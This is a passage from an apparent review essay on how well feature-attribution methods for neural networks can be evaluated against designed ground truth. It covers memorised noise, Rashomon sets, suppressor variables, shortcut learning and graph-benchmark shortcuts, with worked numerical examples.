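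Occlusion, LIME and integrated gradients all run the network on off-distribution inputs, such as dimmed photographs or photographs with patches missing. Zhang and colleagues note that trained networks commonly give unintended outputs on such inputs. An attribution computed from those outputs may accurately record what the network did, but the network's test error is no evidence about what the attribution should contain.

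Even the gradient at a real image depends partly on how the network treats inputs unlike the data. Bordt and colleagues generated digit images with 1,024 pixels each from a model with only ten underlying dimensions. Around each image, small changes in ten directions therefore produce other realistic digits, while changes in the remaining 1,014 directions lead away from the data. They trained a network to more than 99% test accuracy and split each attribution into a part within the ten directions and a part outside them. The first part had visible structure, and the second looked like unrelated spots of positive and negative credit.

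Across six datasets, Bordt and colleagues found that the gradient lay closer to the realistic directions than a random vector would, but less close than integrated gradients and the two other methods they tested. Under standard training, the gradient's alignment got worse as the network fitted the labels more closely. They also show that good performance on new data does not by itself imply alignment. They recommend designing explanation methods to produce aligned attributions, since people find these more structured. That seems to me an argument about plausibility. The spotty part of the gradient may faithfully describe how the network reacts to unrealistic changes, even if it doesn't help a person understand why the network recognised a 3.

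### Memorised noise

The bounds also require error to be measured on new data, because a network can have zero training error without having learned anything about the designed features. A linear model with 54 columns of random numbers can reproduce any 54 labels exactly, because it has one adjustable weight for each label. Amiri and colleagues' networks reached perfect accuracy on their 54 training rows, but they could have done so by relying heavily on noise.

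Bombari and Mondelli (2023), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, analyse how networks memorise noise that is unrelated to the label. Each input consists of a core part, which determines the label, and an independent noise part. In one experiment, they trained networks on images surrounded by random noise, then blanked out the images and showed the networks only the noise. The noise has no general connection to the labels, but a network that has memorised which background came with which label can still answer correctly more often than chance.

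For a family of simplified networks that fit the training data perfectly, they derive the bound

Cov(f(noise only), label) ≤ γ · √R · √Var(label)

The left side is the covariance between the network's output on a training example's noise and that example's label. R is the error on new data of a network trained without that example. γ measures how similar the full example and its noise-only version are under the model, and depends on the model's design, including the activation function. If R is zero, memorisation in this sense is zero too. This agrees with the first bound, and experiments by Bombari and Mondelli on standard image datasets and several kinds of network follow the same pattern.

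Bombari and Mondelli's bound on memorisation scales with the square root of the error on new data, so reducing that error by a factor of 100 reduces the bound only by a factor of 10. An evaluator who explains training examples may therefore see effects of memorised noise that would be much weaker on test examples. Stopping training before the network memorises anything does not fully solve this problem because, as they note, memorisation can be optimal for accuracy, and large networks often perform best when trained to zero training error.

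Memorisation can also keep a network from learning to rely on a designed feature. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) studies data with a core feature, noise unique to each example, and a shortcut that is right for most examples. The model quickly learns the shortcut, then memorises the remaining examples by their noise. It reaches zero training loss without learning to rely on the core feature. When the noise is removed, the model cannot memorise and generalises well. With the noise present, both the "all" claim and the "only" claim are false despite the perfect training loss.

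### Many equally good models

The models that mix x₁ with its copy are an example of the Rashomon effect, where many models are about equally accurate but use different information. The statistician Leo Breiman described it in 2001 and named it after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much reliance on a feature can vary among models with similarly low error. They define the Rashomon set as all models of a given type whose error is at most ε above that of a reference model. To measure how much one model relies on a feature, they replace the feature's value in each row with a value from another row and divide the resulting error by the original error. A ratio of 1 means no reliance. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest ratio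 in the Rashomon set to the highest. If even the lowest ratio is large, every model in the set relies on the feature.

The threshold Tⱼ, the excess error of the best model without feature j, determines when this happens. A scrambled feature carries no information about the label, so a network that receives it can do no better than that model. Scrambling must therefore raise a network's error by at least Tⱼ minus the network's original excess error. If the reference model is f* and ε is smaller than Tⱼ, every model in the Rashomon set relies on feature j. If ε is at least Tⱼ, and the models under consideration include the best one that ignores j, that model belongs to the set and the lowest ratio is at most 1.

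Fisher and colleagues applied model class reliance to COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they studied models that predicted its scores well, and concluded that race, sex and unmeasured proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of those models relied on these features as much as COMPAS did. Someone evaluating attributions is in a better position because they have both the network and the rule behind the data. However, Fisher and colleagues describe calculating model class reliance for neural networks as an open problem, and *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that importance measures computed over a Rashomon set can be unstable when the data change slightly.

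The existence of many good models doesn't prove that training will return an unexpected one. But D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give reasons to doubt that training reliably prefers models that use the designed features. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data, much as a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. If the procedure responds only to performance, its choice among these models is arbitrary. In their experiments, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training, could change which shortcuts the network learned.

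D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the best predictor has to use a shortcut. They mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The surgeons may have known things that the photograph doesn't show. If so, the marks add information and their threshold is above zero, so a sufficiently low error would prove that the network uses the ink. With underspecification, the lesion and the shortcut are each enough for a correct answer, so both thresholds are zero or close to it, and no level of accuracy shows which one the network uses.

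For this reason, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, object to scoring explanations against a fixed ground truth. They argue that such scores reward an attribution method for giving the same explanation of every model in the set, when people need explanations to tell the models apart. In the example with copies, which is an extreme case, one random seed might produce a network that reads x₁ and another a network that reads x₂. An evaluator who treats x₁ as the correct answer will then mark a faithful attribution right for the first network and wrong for the second, although both have zero error.

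## Can the best possible network need a feature that is pure noise?

It can. Some features say nothing about the label by themselves but reveal the noise in another feature, so a model that subtracts them predicts better. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified formula, the blood glucose reading is

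glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if the patient has diabetes) + random noise

where the random noise has a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 135 after no breakfast almost certainly means diabetes, because a healthy patient would average 85. The same reading after a carbohydrate intake of 110 is unremarkable, because a healthy patient would then average 129. Breakfast has no connection with whether the patient has diabetes, but a good model needs to know about it.

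The smallest version of the problem has one label and two features:

y = z
x₁ = z + d
x₂ = d

Here z is the signal and d is a disturbance. They are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) introduces suppressors with the same equations, except that its z is always 1 or −1.

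A model given only x₁ cannot separate the signal from the disturbance. Its best linear prediction is 0.5x₁, which misses the label by 0.5d − 0.5z, for a mean squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A model given both features can compute x₁ − x₂, which equals z, so its error is zero. The best model therefore gives x₂ a weight of −1, although x₂ is independent of the label. If z = 1 and d = 2, the features are (3, 2), the prediction is 1, and multiplying each weight by its feature's value gives an attribution of (3, −2).

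### Why a lower error brings more reliance on noise

The earlier bound on how far noise can move a network's output relies on the noise features adding no information about the label once the designed features are known. That assumption fails here, because x₂ determines the label once x₁ is known. If z and d are normally distributed, the output x₁ − x₂ still has a variance of 0.5 when x₁ is held fixed, but its excess error is zero. The bound would therefore require 0.5 to be at most 0.

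The threshold for proving that a network uses a feature still holds, but it now counts against the low-error assumption. No model that ignores x₂ can have an error below 0.5, so a low error proves that the network does use the noise feature. For linear models the relationship is exact. If the weight on x₂ is −b, the best weight on x₁ is (1 + b)/2, and the lowest possible error is (1 − b)²/2:

| Weight on x₂ | Best weight on x₁ | Squared error |
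|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 |

If an evaluator keeps training a model until its error is low enough to trust the "only" claim, the model will violate that claim more.

The best possible network cannot need noise that is independent of everything else. The noise columns in the ten-column tables, for example, carry no information about the other columns. An image's background may not be independent of the object, however. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, point out that part of a photograph's background may show the general lighting, which a model can use to correct the brightness of the object. This exposes a gap in the argument that Arras and colleagues and Domeniconi and colleagues made for their backgrounds, because a background that gives no clue by itself could still help a network that also sees the object.

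### Two ways to change a feature

It is unclear whether x₁ − x₂ "uses" x₂. If the disturbance grows by 1, both features grow by 1 and the prediction stays the same. The prediction is z, which is independent of x₂. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) say in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that such cases call into question what it means for a model to use a feature.

But if a clerk mistypes an x₂ value but not x₁, the prediction changes by the full size of the mistake. If the x₂ column breaks and contains only zeros, the model outputs x₁, with a squared error of 1. That is no better than always predicting zero, and twice the error of the model that doesn't use x₂.

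Both descriptions are true because the prediction stays the same when the real-world source of x₂ changes, but not when only the x₂ column is changed. The dispute about suppressors is largely about which of these facts an attribution should reflect.

### The case for giving the suppressor no credit

Haufe, Wilming, Clark and their colleagues regard credit for x₂ as an error. Under their proposed statistical association property, a method may mark a feature as important only if that feature is statistically associated with the label. One could check for this association in the data without looking at a network.

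The main argument of Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, is about how people read attributions. They imagine a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. The best model corrects the marker for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that sex was "important" may conclude that it is a risk factor. Another, who knows that it isn't, may decide the model is untrustworthy.

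Most popular methods fail the requirement. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for many of them on a two-feature problem where they could vary the correlation between the two features' noise. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and both the conditional and the more common version of SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor, x₂. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't help, because the suppressor can have the larger weight. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the best model's weight on x₂ is slightly larger in size than its weight on x₁, and in other settings it is more than twice as large.

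The methods that gave x₂ exactly zero all used the data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example above, the output is z, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

The group has also tested trained models. For their linear benchmark, Wilming, Budding and colleagues generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners, so a model could use the upper-right corner to remove the disturbance from the upper-left one. When the signal was strongest, logistic regression classified the images almost perfectly.

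Wilming and colleagues scored each method by the chance that a randomly chosen signal pixel would rank above a randomly chosen other pixel, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values levelled off at around 0.6. SHAP did moderately well, and Pattern and three related methods approached 1. Some methods gave the upper-right corner, which has no signal, more credit than the lower-left corner, which has signal and nothing else of importance. They suggest that these methods mostly show how the model extracts the signal rather than where it is. A defender of the methods would say something similar in their favour.

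Two of the most successful methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, produced maps for a single image that closely matched their maps for the whole dataset and barely resembled the image. A method can evidently do well on this benchmark with maps that reflect the training data and reveal little about the individual prediction.

### Suppressors in deeper networks

XAI-TRIS extends the test to non-linear problems. Clark and colleagues placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on 64-by-64-pixel backgrounds and made 40,000 images for each version of each task. In the simplest task, each shape has a fixed position. In others, the shape multiplies the background, moves and rotates, or forms an XOR pattern with a second shape. The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or ordinary photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels vary together, so a network can use a background pixel near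 the shape to help subtract the noise from the shape.

They trained logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, requiring at least 80% test accuracy, and compared sixteen attribution methods. One of their scores closely follows the mass accuracy of Arras and colleagues and uses the shape as the mask.

Scores were usually lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise. With smoothed noise, a simple edge-detection filter beat nearly every attribution method on both the moving-shapes task and the XOR task. Both neural networks were at least 99.5% accurate on the moving-shapes task with this noise.

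Clark and colleagues attribute the lower scores to suppressors. The comparison is slightly confounded, because in three of the four tasks they also gave the shape less weight relative to the background when the noise was smoothed. The scores also don't establish whether the networks used the background pixels or the methods credited them by mistake, which is the blame problem again. The edge filter's success is harder to dismiss, but it is also a problem for the benchmark, because the filter doesn't use the network at all and so a good score doesn't prove that a map describes one.

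Newer methods try to remove suppressors from explanations of non-linear models. One of them, PatternLocal, was introduced by Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. It takes a linear approximation near the input, such as the one LIME produces, and converts the weights, which show how to recover the prediction from the features, into a description of how the features vary with the prediction. After extensive tuning, PatternLocal consistently beat the other methods on XAI-TRIS. Since that benchmark counts any credit outside the shapes as wrong, this is good evidence that PatternLocal gives suppressors less credit, but it doesn't show how well the method describes a network that relies on them.

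### Features that matter only together

Read strictly, the group's requirement would forbid credit to every pixel of both shapes in the XOR task, even though only those pixels determine the class. Every image contains both shapes, each either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the class depends on whether the two have the same sign. Each sign is equally common in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label.

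Clark and colleagues avoid this result by also accepting features that are "associated to it by construction". They describe their answer key for XOR as equivalent to the earlier definition, but the two differ for single pixels.

Martin and Haufe accept that looking at features one at a time is not enough. Their example, the product of two variables that are 0 or 1, doesn't show this, because each variable is associated with the product, but XOR does. Once a method evaluates features together, however, a suppressor and an XOR feature are hard to tell apart, because each is independent of the label by itself and informative in combination.

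Martin and Haufe distinguish the two cases by their causes. Diabetes and breakfast both raise glucose. Among patients with the same high reading, those who ate a large breakfast are less likely to have diabetes, because the breakfast explains the reading. Breakfast and diabetes are linked only when we take glucose into account. In XOR, by contrast, the features jointly determine the label.

cc-Shapley therefore changes one step of the Shapley calculation. It measures what a feature adds to the others as if an experimenter had set the others to their values, whereas the usual version treats those values as observed. If an experimenter forced x₁ to equal 3, x₁ would no longer depend on z or d, and learning x₂ would reveal nothing about the label. For the input (3, 2), with z and d following bell curves, conditional SHAP gives the best model an attribution of (1.25, −0.25), while cc-Shapley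 gives (1.25, 0).

This solves the problem on its own terms, but the user must already know which variables cause which, and that is often what a scientist hopes to find out. The definition also depends only on the label and the distribution of the data, not on a trained network. Two networks that compute different things from the same data would therefore get the same attribution, so an auditor cannot use cc-Shapley to find out which of them uses the x₂ column.

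### The case for reporting what the model uses

The opposing view is that an attribution explains a model and should credit whatever the model responds to. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give this view a qualified defence in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (This is not the Chen group that built the ten-column tables.) They call the choice between being true to the model and being true to the data "application dependent", but consider the former best for most uses of explainable AI.

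They compared the two versions of SHAP on two problems. The first was a logistic regression that predicts whether a borrower will default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set up to ten of the top features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the common version of SHAP, which treats features as independent, than with the conditional version. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because in a linear model the common version's attribution for a feature is exactly the change in the model's score from setting that feature to its average. The experiment therefore does more to illustrate what the common version measures than to show that applicants need that measurement.

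The second problem used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by adding up their values and some noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a group of similar ones and drop the rest. The conditional version recovered more of the 40 genes because it shares credit with correlated genes that the model had dropped. They got a similar benefit by fitting a linear model that instead spreads its weights over similar genes, and explaining it with the common version. That took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

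The two camps mean different things by "true to the data." Chen and colleagues mean that correlated features that are informative about the outcome should share credit. The conditional version does this, but it still gives the suppressor −0.25 in the example above, so it would fail the requirement of Haufe and colleagues. It also gave credit to body mass index in a model of deaths within five years that Chen and colleagues had trained without that feature.

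Recent papers still disagree about whether the model can serve as ground truth. An April 2026 version of *Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that faithfulness to the model is insufficient for the purposes people have in mind. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the model as ground truth, and want explanations to describe how it reaches its prediction even if it relies on spurious or undesirable correlations. They measure a component's importance by how much removing it changes the output. If removing x₂ means setting it to zero, the prediction for (3, 2) goes from 1 to 3, and x₂ gets −2.

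### Which answer serves which purpose

Much of the disagreement disappears once someone says what the attribution is for. An engineer predicting what will happen if a sensor fails needs to know that the network uses x₂, and so does a developer who wants to delete unused columns. Haufe and colleagues grant that a developer may want the full set of features a model uses, and Wilming, Budding and colleagues grant that a feature's influence on the output can be useful for debugging.

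A biologist looking for genes related to a disease needs the opposite. If an explanation credits a suppressor, the laboratory could end up studying a gene that has nothing to do with the disease. An explanation that leaves out x₂ would serve this biologist better, even though it describes the model less well.

Audits for discrimination need both kinds of information. Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance or to remove the influence of sex from another feature. An auditor given an attribution of zero would not learn that the model uses sex, while an auditor given an attribution of −2 would learn that it does, but not why.

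This choice determines what an attribution method's score means. A benchmark that penalises credit for suppressors can test whether it is safe to read a method's output as a list of features related to the label, but it cannot also test faithfulness. The best possible model for x₁ and x₂ depends on both, so a faithful account of how it responds to its inputs must lose points on this benchmark, even if the model's error is very low.

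### How often researchers read attributions as facts about the data

The worry that people will misread attributions is well founded. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that used one of them to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data, such as whether a feature had a positive or negative effect on the outcome, how the features ranked, or which were most influential. One paper used SHAP to say which smartphone features customers prefer, and another to say what satisfies hotel guests.

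Ragodos and colleagues then tested whether such conclusions would be right. They simulated data from linear formulas, so they knew each feature's marginal effect, meaning how the outcome changes with that feature. They checked whether the attributions had the right signs, ranked the features correctly and identified the most important ones. SHAP and LIME typically failed to get even the signs right, and their attributions matched the marginal effects less well as the number of features grew. This happened even when the features were independent of one another and the model predicted well, so suppressors cannot be the whole explanation.

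For SHAP, part of the reason is that the score depends on how far the feature is from its average. If a feature has a weight of 2 and an average of 1, SHAP gives it 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 when it equals 3, and 2 × (0 − 1) = −2 when it equals 0. The marginal effect is 2 in both cases, so a researcher who read the second score as a negative effect would get the sign wrong.

Ragodos and colleagues also use a different standard from Haufe and colleagues, although both standards concern the data. In the suppressor example, the label falls by 1 when x₂ rises by 1 and x₁ stays fixed, so the marginal effect of x₂ is −1, but its association with the label is zero. A researcher who wants an attribution to be true to the data still has to say which of these two quantities it should match.

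Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average improved the match with the marginal effects, and averaging the explanations of several accurate models also showed promise. Neither method removed the problem. Ragodos and colleagues advise business researchers to use attributions only to suggest hypotheses about the data, and to test those hypotheses by other means.

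## Which features do accurate networks turn out to use when someone checks?

Some accurate networks use the features that the dataset's designer intended. Others ignore most of those features, or rely on something the designer never noticed. Researchers have found this by altering the inputs of trained networks and watching how the outputs change. Many of these checks are small, and a few prove less than the researchers claim.

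### Testing each part alone

Zhang and colleagues ran one of the smallest checks, on a dataset of two images, one for each class. The first image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top-left edge. The second had a round object in the centre and another at the lower-right edge. All four objects were designed features. The trained network classified both images correctly. They then split each image in two, so that one half-image had only the central object and the other only the edge object. The network classified both edge objects correctly but only one of the two central objects, which is no better than guessing. They conclude that the network "completely ignored" the object in the centre.

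Four predictions cannot prove that. Let c be 1 for a central rectangle, −1 for a round central object and 0 for an empty centre, and let e describe the edge in the same way. Suppose a network computes

c + 2e + 1.5

and answers "rectangles" if the result is positive. It classifies both full images correctly (4.5 and −1.5) and both edge objects correctly (3.5 and −0.5). But it answers "rectangles" for both central objects (2.5 and 0.5), so it gets one wrong. This network would produce exactly the reported accuracies, even though the central object affects its score half as much as the edge object does. To show that the network ignored the centre, one would have to show that its score stays the same when the central object changes.

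The experiment shows that a network can classify every image correctly without needing all the designed features. It used two images, both for training, so it can't show how often this happens. The edge objects differ in position as well as shape, so the network may have learned only which corner was occupied.

Zhou and colleagues checked a dataset from an earlier evaluation, in which Adebayo and colleagues (2020) had combined pictures of dogs and birds with backgrounds that always matched the animal. Adebayo and colleagues' network was accurate on the backgrounds alone, so they treated the background as the only correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone and on the two together, though they give no figures. A network that can recognise an animal without a background must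 be able to use the animal's features, so it is hard to defend treating only the background as correct.

Cutting a picture apart can also leave clues behind. Zhou and colleagues point out that a background with a dog-shaped hole still reveals that the missing animal was a dog. And a network might use the animal only when the background is missing, in which case its accuracy on cut-out animals would reveal little about how it classifies whole pictures. Putting a dog on a bird's background and checking how the network classifies the picture would be more informative.

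### Swapping one half of a picture

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test of this kind in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They placed handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset above small photographs from CIFAR-10, so that every image in the first class had a zero above a car and every image in the second had a one above a truck. They made 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

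Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. To find out what they used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. The networks could no longer separate the classes when the digits were randomised, but the distribution of their scores stayed essentially the same when the photographs were. So the networks relied on the digits and made almost no use of whether the photograph showed a car or a truck.

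The networks could learn the photographs, and one of the four designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone. That design ignored the photographs in the combined images because the digits were easier to learn and sufficient on their own.

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in tables of numbers, where they defined a column as easier if a classifier needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. In a simple column, positive numbers belong to one class and negative numbers to the other. In a complex column, the classes alternate across five or seven bands of the number line. They trained one type of network on data with one simple column and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The network used only the simple column. Randomising all 249 complex columns left its ranking of the examples perfect, while randomising the simple column reduced it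 to chance.

An evaluator who listed all 250 columns as the correct attribution would have an answer key with 249 mistakes.

In another experiment, the simple column was noisy, so a network using it alone could reach only 95% accuracy, while a network using any one of the complex columns could reach 100%. Six networks of different sizes still relied on the noisy column and reached about 95% on new data, even though Shah and colleagues had tried many training settings and kept the networks that did best on validation data. An evaluator who knew that 100% was attainable would have seen the five points of excess error as a warning. The experiment with digits and photographs had no excess error, so an evaluator would not have had this warning.

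Shah and colleagues analysed a simplified dataset with one simple column, one three-band column and many noise columns. They proved that a network with one hidden layer learns to rely on the simple column, while the weights on the three-band column hardly move from their random starting values. In their experiments, neither combining several networks nor training them to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs made them use the complex features.

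Later work suggests that networks don't always ignore the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digits and photographs with a method that treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, and reports finding networks that use the photographs. Each image can be classified from either half, so these networks can be as accurate as those that ignore the photographs.

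### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning is the tendency of networks to rely on shortcuts even when better features are present. Well-known examples include image classifiers that use texture instead of shape, or the background instead of the object. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain this tendency in terms of a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They generated datasets with two hidden features, varied both properties, and measured how far networks over-relied on the more available feature at the expense of the more predictive one. They concluded that the tendency is a fundamental characteristic of deep non-linear networks.

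This explains why the low-error assumption fails in a predictable direction. A designer controls predictivity by writing the rule that sets the labels, but availability depends partly on the network. Zhou and colleagues warn that a network may not easily tell apart features that people easily can.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes estimating availability on realistic data with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on others. A network learns the kernel's leading patterns fastest, and a feature is more available if labels based on it closely match those patterns. An evaluator could use this measure to identify the designed features a network is most likely to neglect.

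Most of this evidence comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies demonstrated simplicity bias on partly synthetic datasets because features are hard to define in other data. This seriously limits what the evidence can show about how often networks take shortcuts in hospitals, but it matters less here because evaluations of attribution methods also use artificial data.

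### Features that carry no information

Experiments so far mostly contradict the claim that accurate networks use all the designed features, but are more consistent with the claim that these networks use only those features.

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten zero or one, which determines the class. The other contains a square crossed by two diagonals, which appears in both classes. The trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy on new images. When the researchers blanked out the block with the square, the predictions stayed the same on almost every image.

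This is good evidence that the networks' decisions came from the digits. It is weaker evidence about their scores, which could change without changing the decision. It is also unclear what "uses only the digit" means when the digit can be in either place. The same researchers made a simplified dataset to study this. Each input has ten cells. One of the first five holds the label, 1 or −1, and all the others hold zero. A network that adds up the first five cells is always right. It is equally sensitive to all five, even though only one holds the label in any given input.

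Trained networks behaved much like this sum. They were 100% accurate, with equal gradients on the first five cells and almost none on the other five, so they had learned to ignore the cells that never hold the label. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to resist adversarial changes, it was also 100% accurate, but its gradient was concentrated on the one cell that held the label. The two networks respond differently to an empty cell, which can't be detected from their accuracy.

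Networks may be more likely to use noise features when there are many more of them. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?*, added growing numbers of random decoy features to datasets with non-linear classes. Most of the interpretation methods they tested had difficulty, and the paper calls such methods "far from being reliable" when a few predictive features are diluted among many irrelevant ones. But each extra decoy also gives a network another chance to fit an accidental pattern in its training data. A method could therefore score poorly either because it credited decoys the network ignores or because it correctly credited decoys the network uses.

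### Houses, triangles and counting edges

Graph benchmarks have received some of the closest scrutiny because their designed features are so specific. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) trained a three-layer network on BA-shapes, where the planted answer is a house-shaped group of nodes. They then showed the network only small pieces of the graph around a node at the left corner where a house's roof meets its wall. The network predicted correctly in nearly all cases, whether it was shown the whole house, only the triangular roof, or only the square beneath it. It was about as certain with either part as with the whole house.

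Entropy measures how uncertain a network is. It is zero when the network gives one class a probability of 1 and rises as the probabilities even out. For nodes at the top of a house, the average entropy was 1.21 with the house, 1.31 with everything the network normally sees, and 1.25 with the node alone. Oddly, the network was less certain with all its usual information than with a single node, which suggests that it may not have been very good at recognising those nodes.

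Himmelhuber and colleagues propose replacing the planted answer with a motif search. The evaluator runs the trained network on several pieces of the graph and takes the piece with the best accuracy and lowest entropy as the ground truth. This is an improvement because the ground truth now depends on the network. But if the triangle and the square are each enough on their own, the search still picks only one, and the network may be using the other, or both, in the full graph.

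Faber and colleagues (2021) had described this problem as redundant evidence in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their list of pitfalls, which also includes:

- **Bias terms:** A network can output one class by default and switch to another only if it finds evidence for it. It then never looks for the motif that is supposed to explain the default class.
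- **Trivial explanations:** If the planted motif is always close to the node in question, a method that simply highlights the nearest nodes will score well without reflecting how the network works.
- **Weak networks:** A network that performs poorly may not use the motif, so a method shouldn't lose points for failing to find it.

The default-class problem occurs in practice. *DT+GNN* (2022) introduces a graph network whose rules people can read as decision trees. On a task that required distinguishing graphs with a house from graphs with a cycle, the network learned to detect houses and treated cycles as "not houses". Its explanations matched the planted answer for houses but not for cycles. In another task, Tree-Cycles, the planted answer is a ring of six nodes attached to a branching tree. The network used the presence of neighbours with exactly two connections, which are common in a ring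 and rare in such a tree, so it did not need to trace the ring.

Three popular graph benchmarks can be solved with a shortcut. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three kinds of network on four graph datasets, and all reached 100% accuracy on training and test data. In one dataset, BA2Motif, each graph contains either a house, which has six edges, or a five-node cycle, which has five. As a result, every graph with a cycle has an average of exactly 2 connections per node, and every graph with a house has an average of 2.08. A network can therefore classify every graph correctly by counting edges. The average number of connections also separates the classes perfectly in two of the other datasets, BA2grid and GridHouse.

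To find out which rule each network had learned, Fontanesi and colleagues compared attributions with two answer keys. One listed the nodes of the planted motifs, and the other listed the nodes with many connections. They used integrated gradients and CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that splits a network's score into a contribution from each node. On GridHouse, where the network must decide whether a graph contains both a grid and a house or only one of them, the average agreement was as follows (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing):

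| Network | CAM, motifs | CAM, connections | Integrated gradients, motifs | Integrated gradients, connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GIN | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| GC | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Under both attribution methods, GESN, a network whose internal weights are random and never trained, appears to count connections. The methods give opposite results for the other two networks. Fontanesi and colleagues side with CAM and suggest that integrated gradients favours well-connected nodes for other reasons. They may be right, but this check uses attributions to learn what a network does, so an evaluator cannot also use it to decide which attribution method to believe.

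Their follow-up, *Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks* (2024), contains results that don't need this circular step. In these three datasets, every node starts with the same uninformative features. In each layer of a GIN or GC network, a node receives information from its direct neighbours, so after one layer its state can depend only on how many neighbours it has. A one-layer network of either kind that classifies these graphs accurately must therefore be using these counts.

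The follow-up included one-layer networks with an average accuracy above 90%, and CAM matched the connections perfectly for both kinds of network. With more layers, CAM matched the motifs more closely and the connections less closely. For GIN networks on BA2Motif, agreement with the motifs rose from 0.78 with one layer to 0.96 with five, while agreement with the connections fell from 1.00 to 0.61. This shift did not occur in a third kind of network, PNA, which has direct access to the number of connections.

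The fourth dataset, HouseColors, supports the low-error assumption. The class depends on whether a graph contains a green house or a blue one, and the average number of connections has the same range in both classes. For all three kinds of network, the attributions from integrated gradients and CAM closely matched the planted houses, scoring between 0.95 and 1.00. Accurate networks seem to have used the intended features when the shortcut was absent.

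### How to check a network before explaining it

An evaluator who wants to rely on designed features could borrow three steps from these experiments. The first is to test the network on each part of the input alone, as Zhang and colleagues did. This is quick, and high accuracy on one part shows that the network can use it. But inputs with missing parts fall outside the training distribution, so failure on them may reflect only how the network responds to blank space.

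Zhou and colleagues describe a way to avoid blank space. To measure how well a network uses one feature, they compare its prediction on one real input with the label of another real input that has the same value of that feature. But if the feature predicts the label perfectly, the two labels are always the same, so the result equals the network's ordinary accuracy, even if the network ignores the feature. For Shah, Tamuly and colleagues' images, this calculation would score the networks as making full use of the photographs if the content it held fixed was "car" or "truck".

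The second step is to resample one feature from other inputs while holding the rest fixed. Each part then looks realistic, but the combination may be new to the network, such as a zero above a truck. If two features always agree in the data, any test that separates them must create such combinations.

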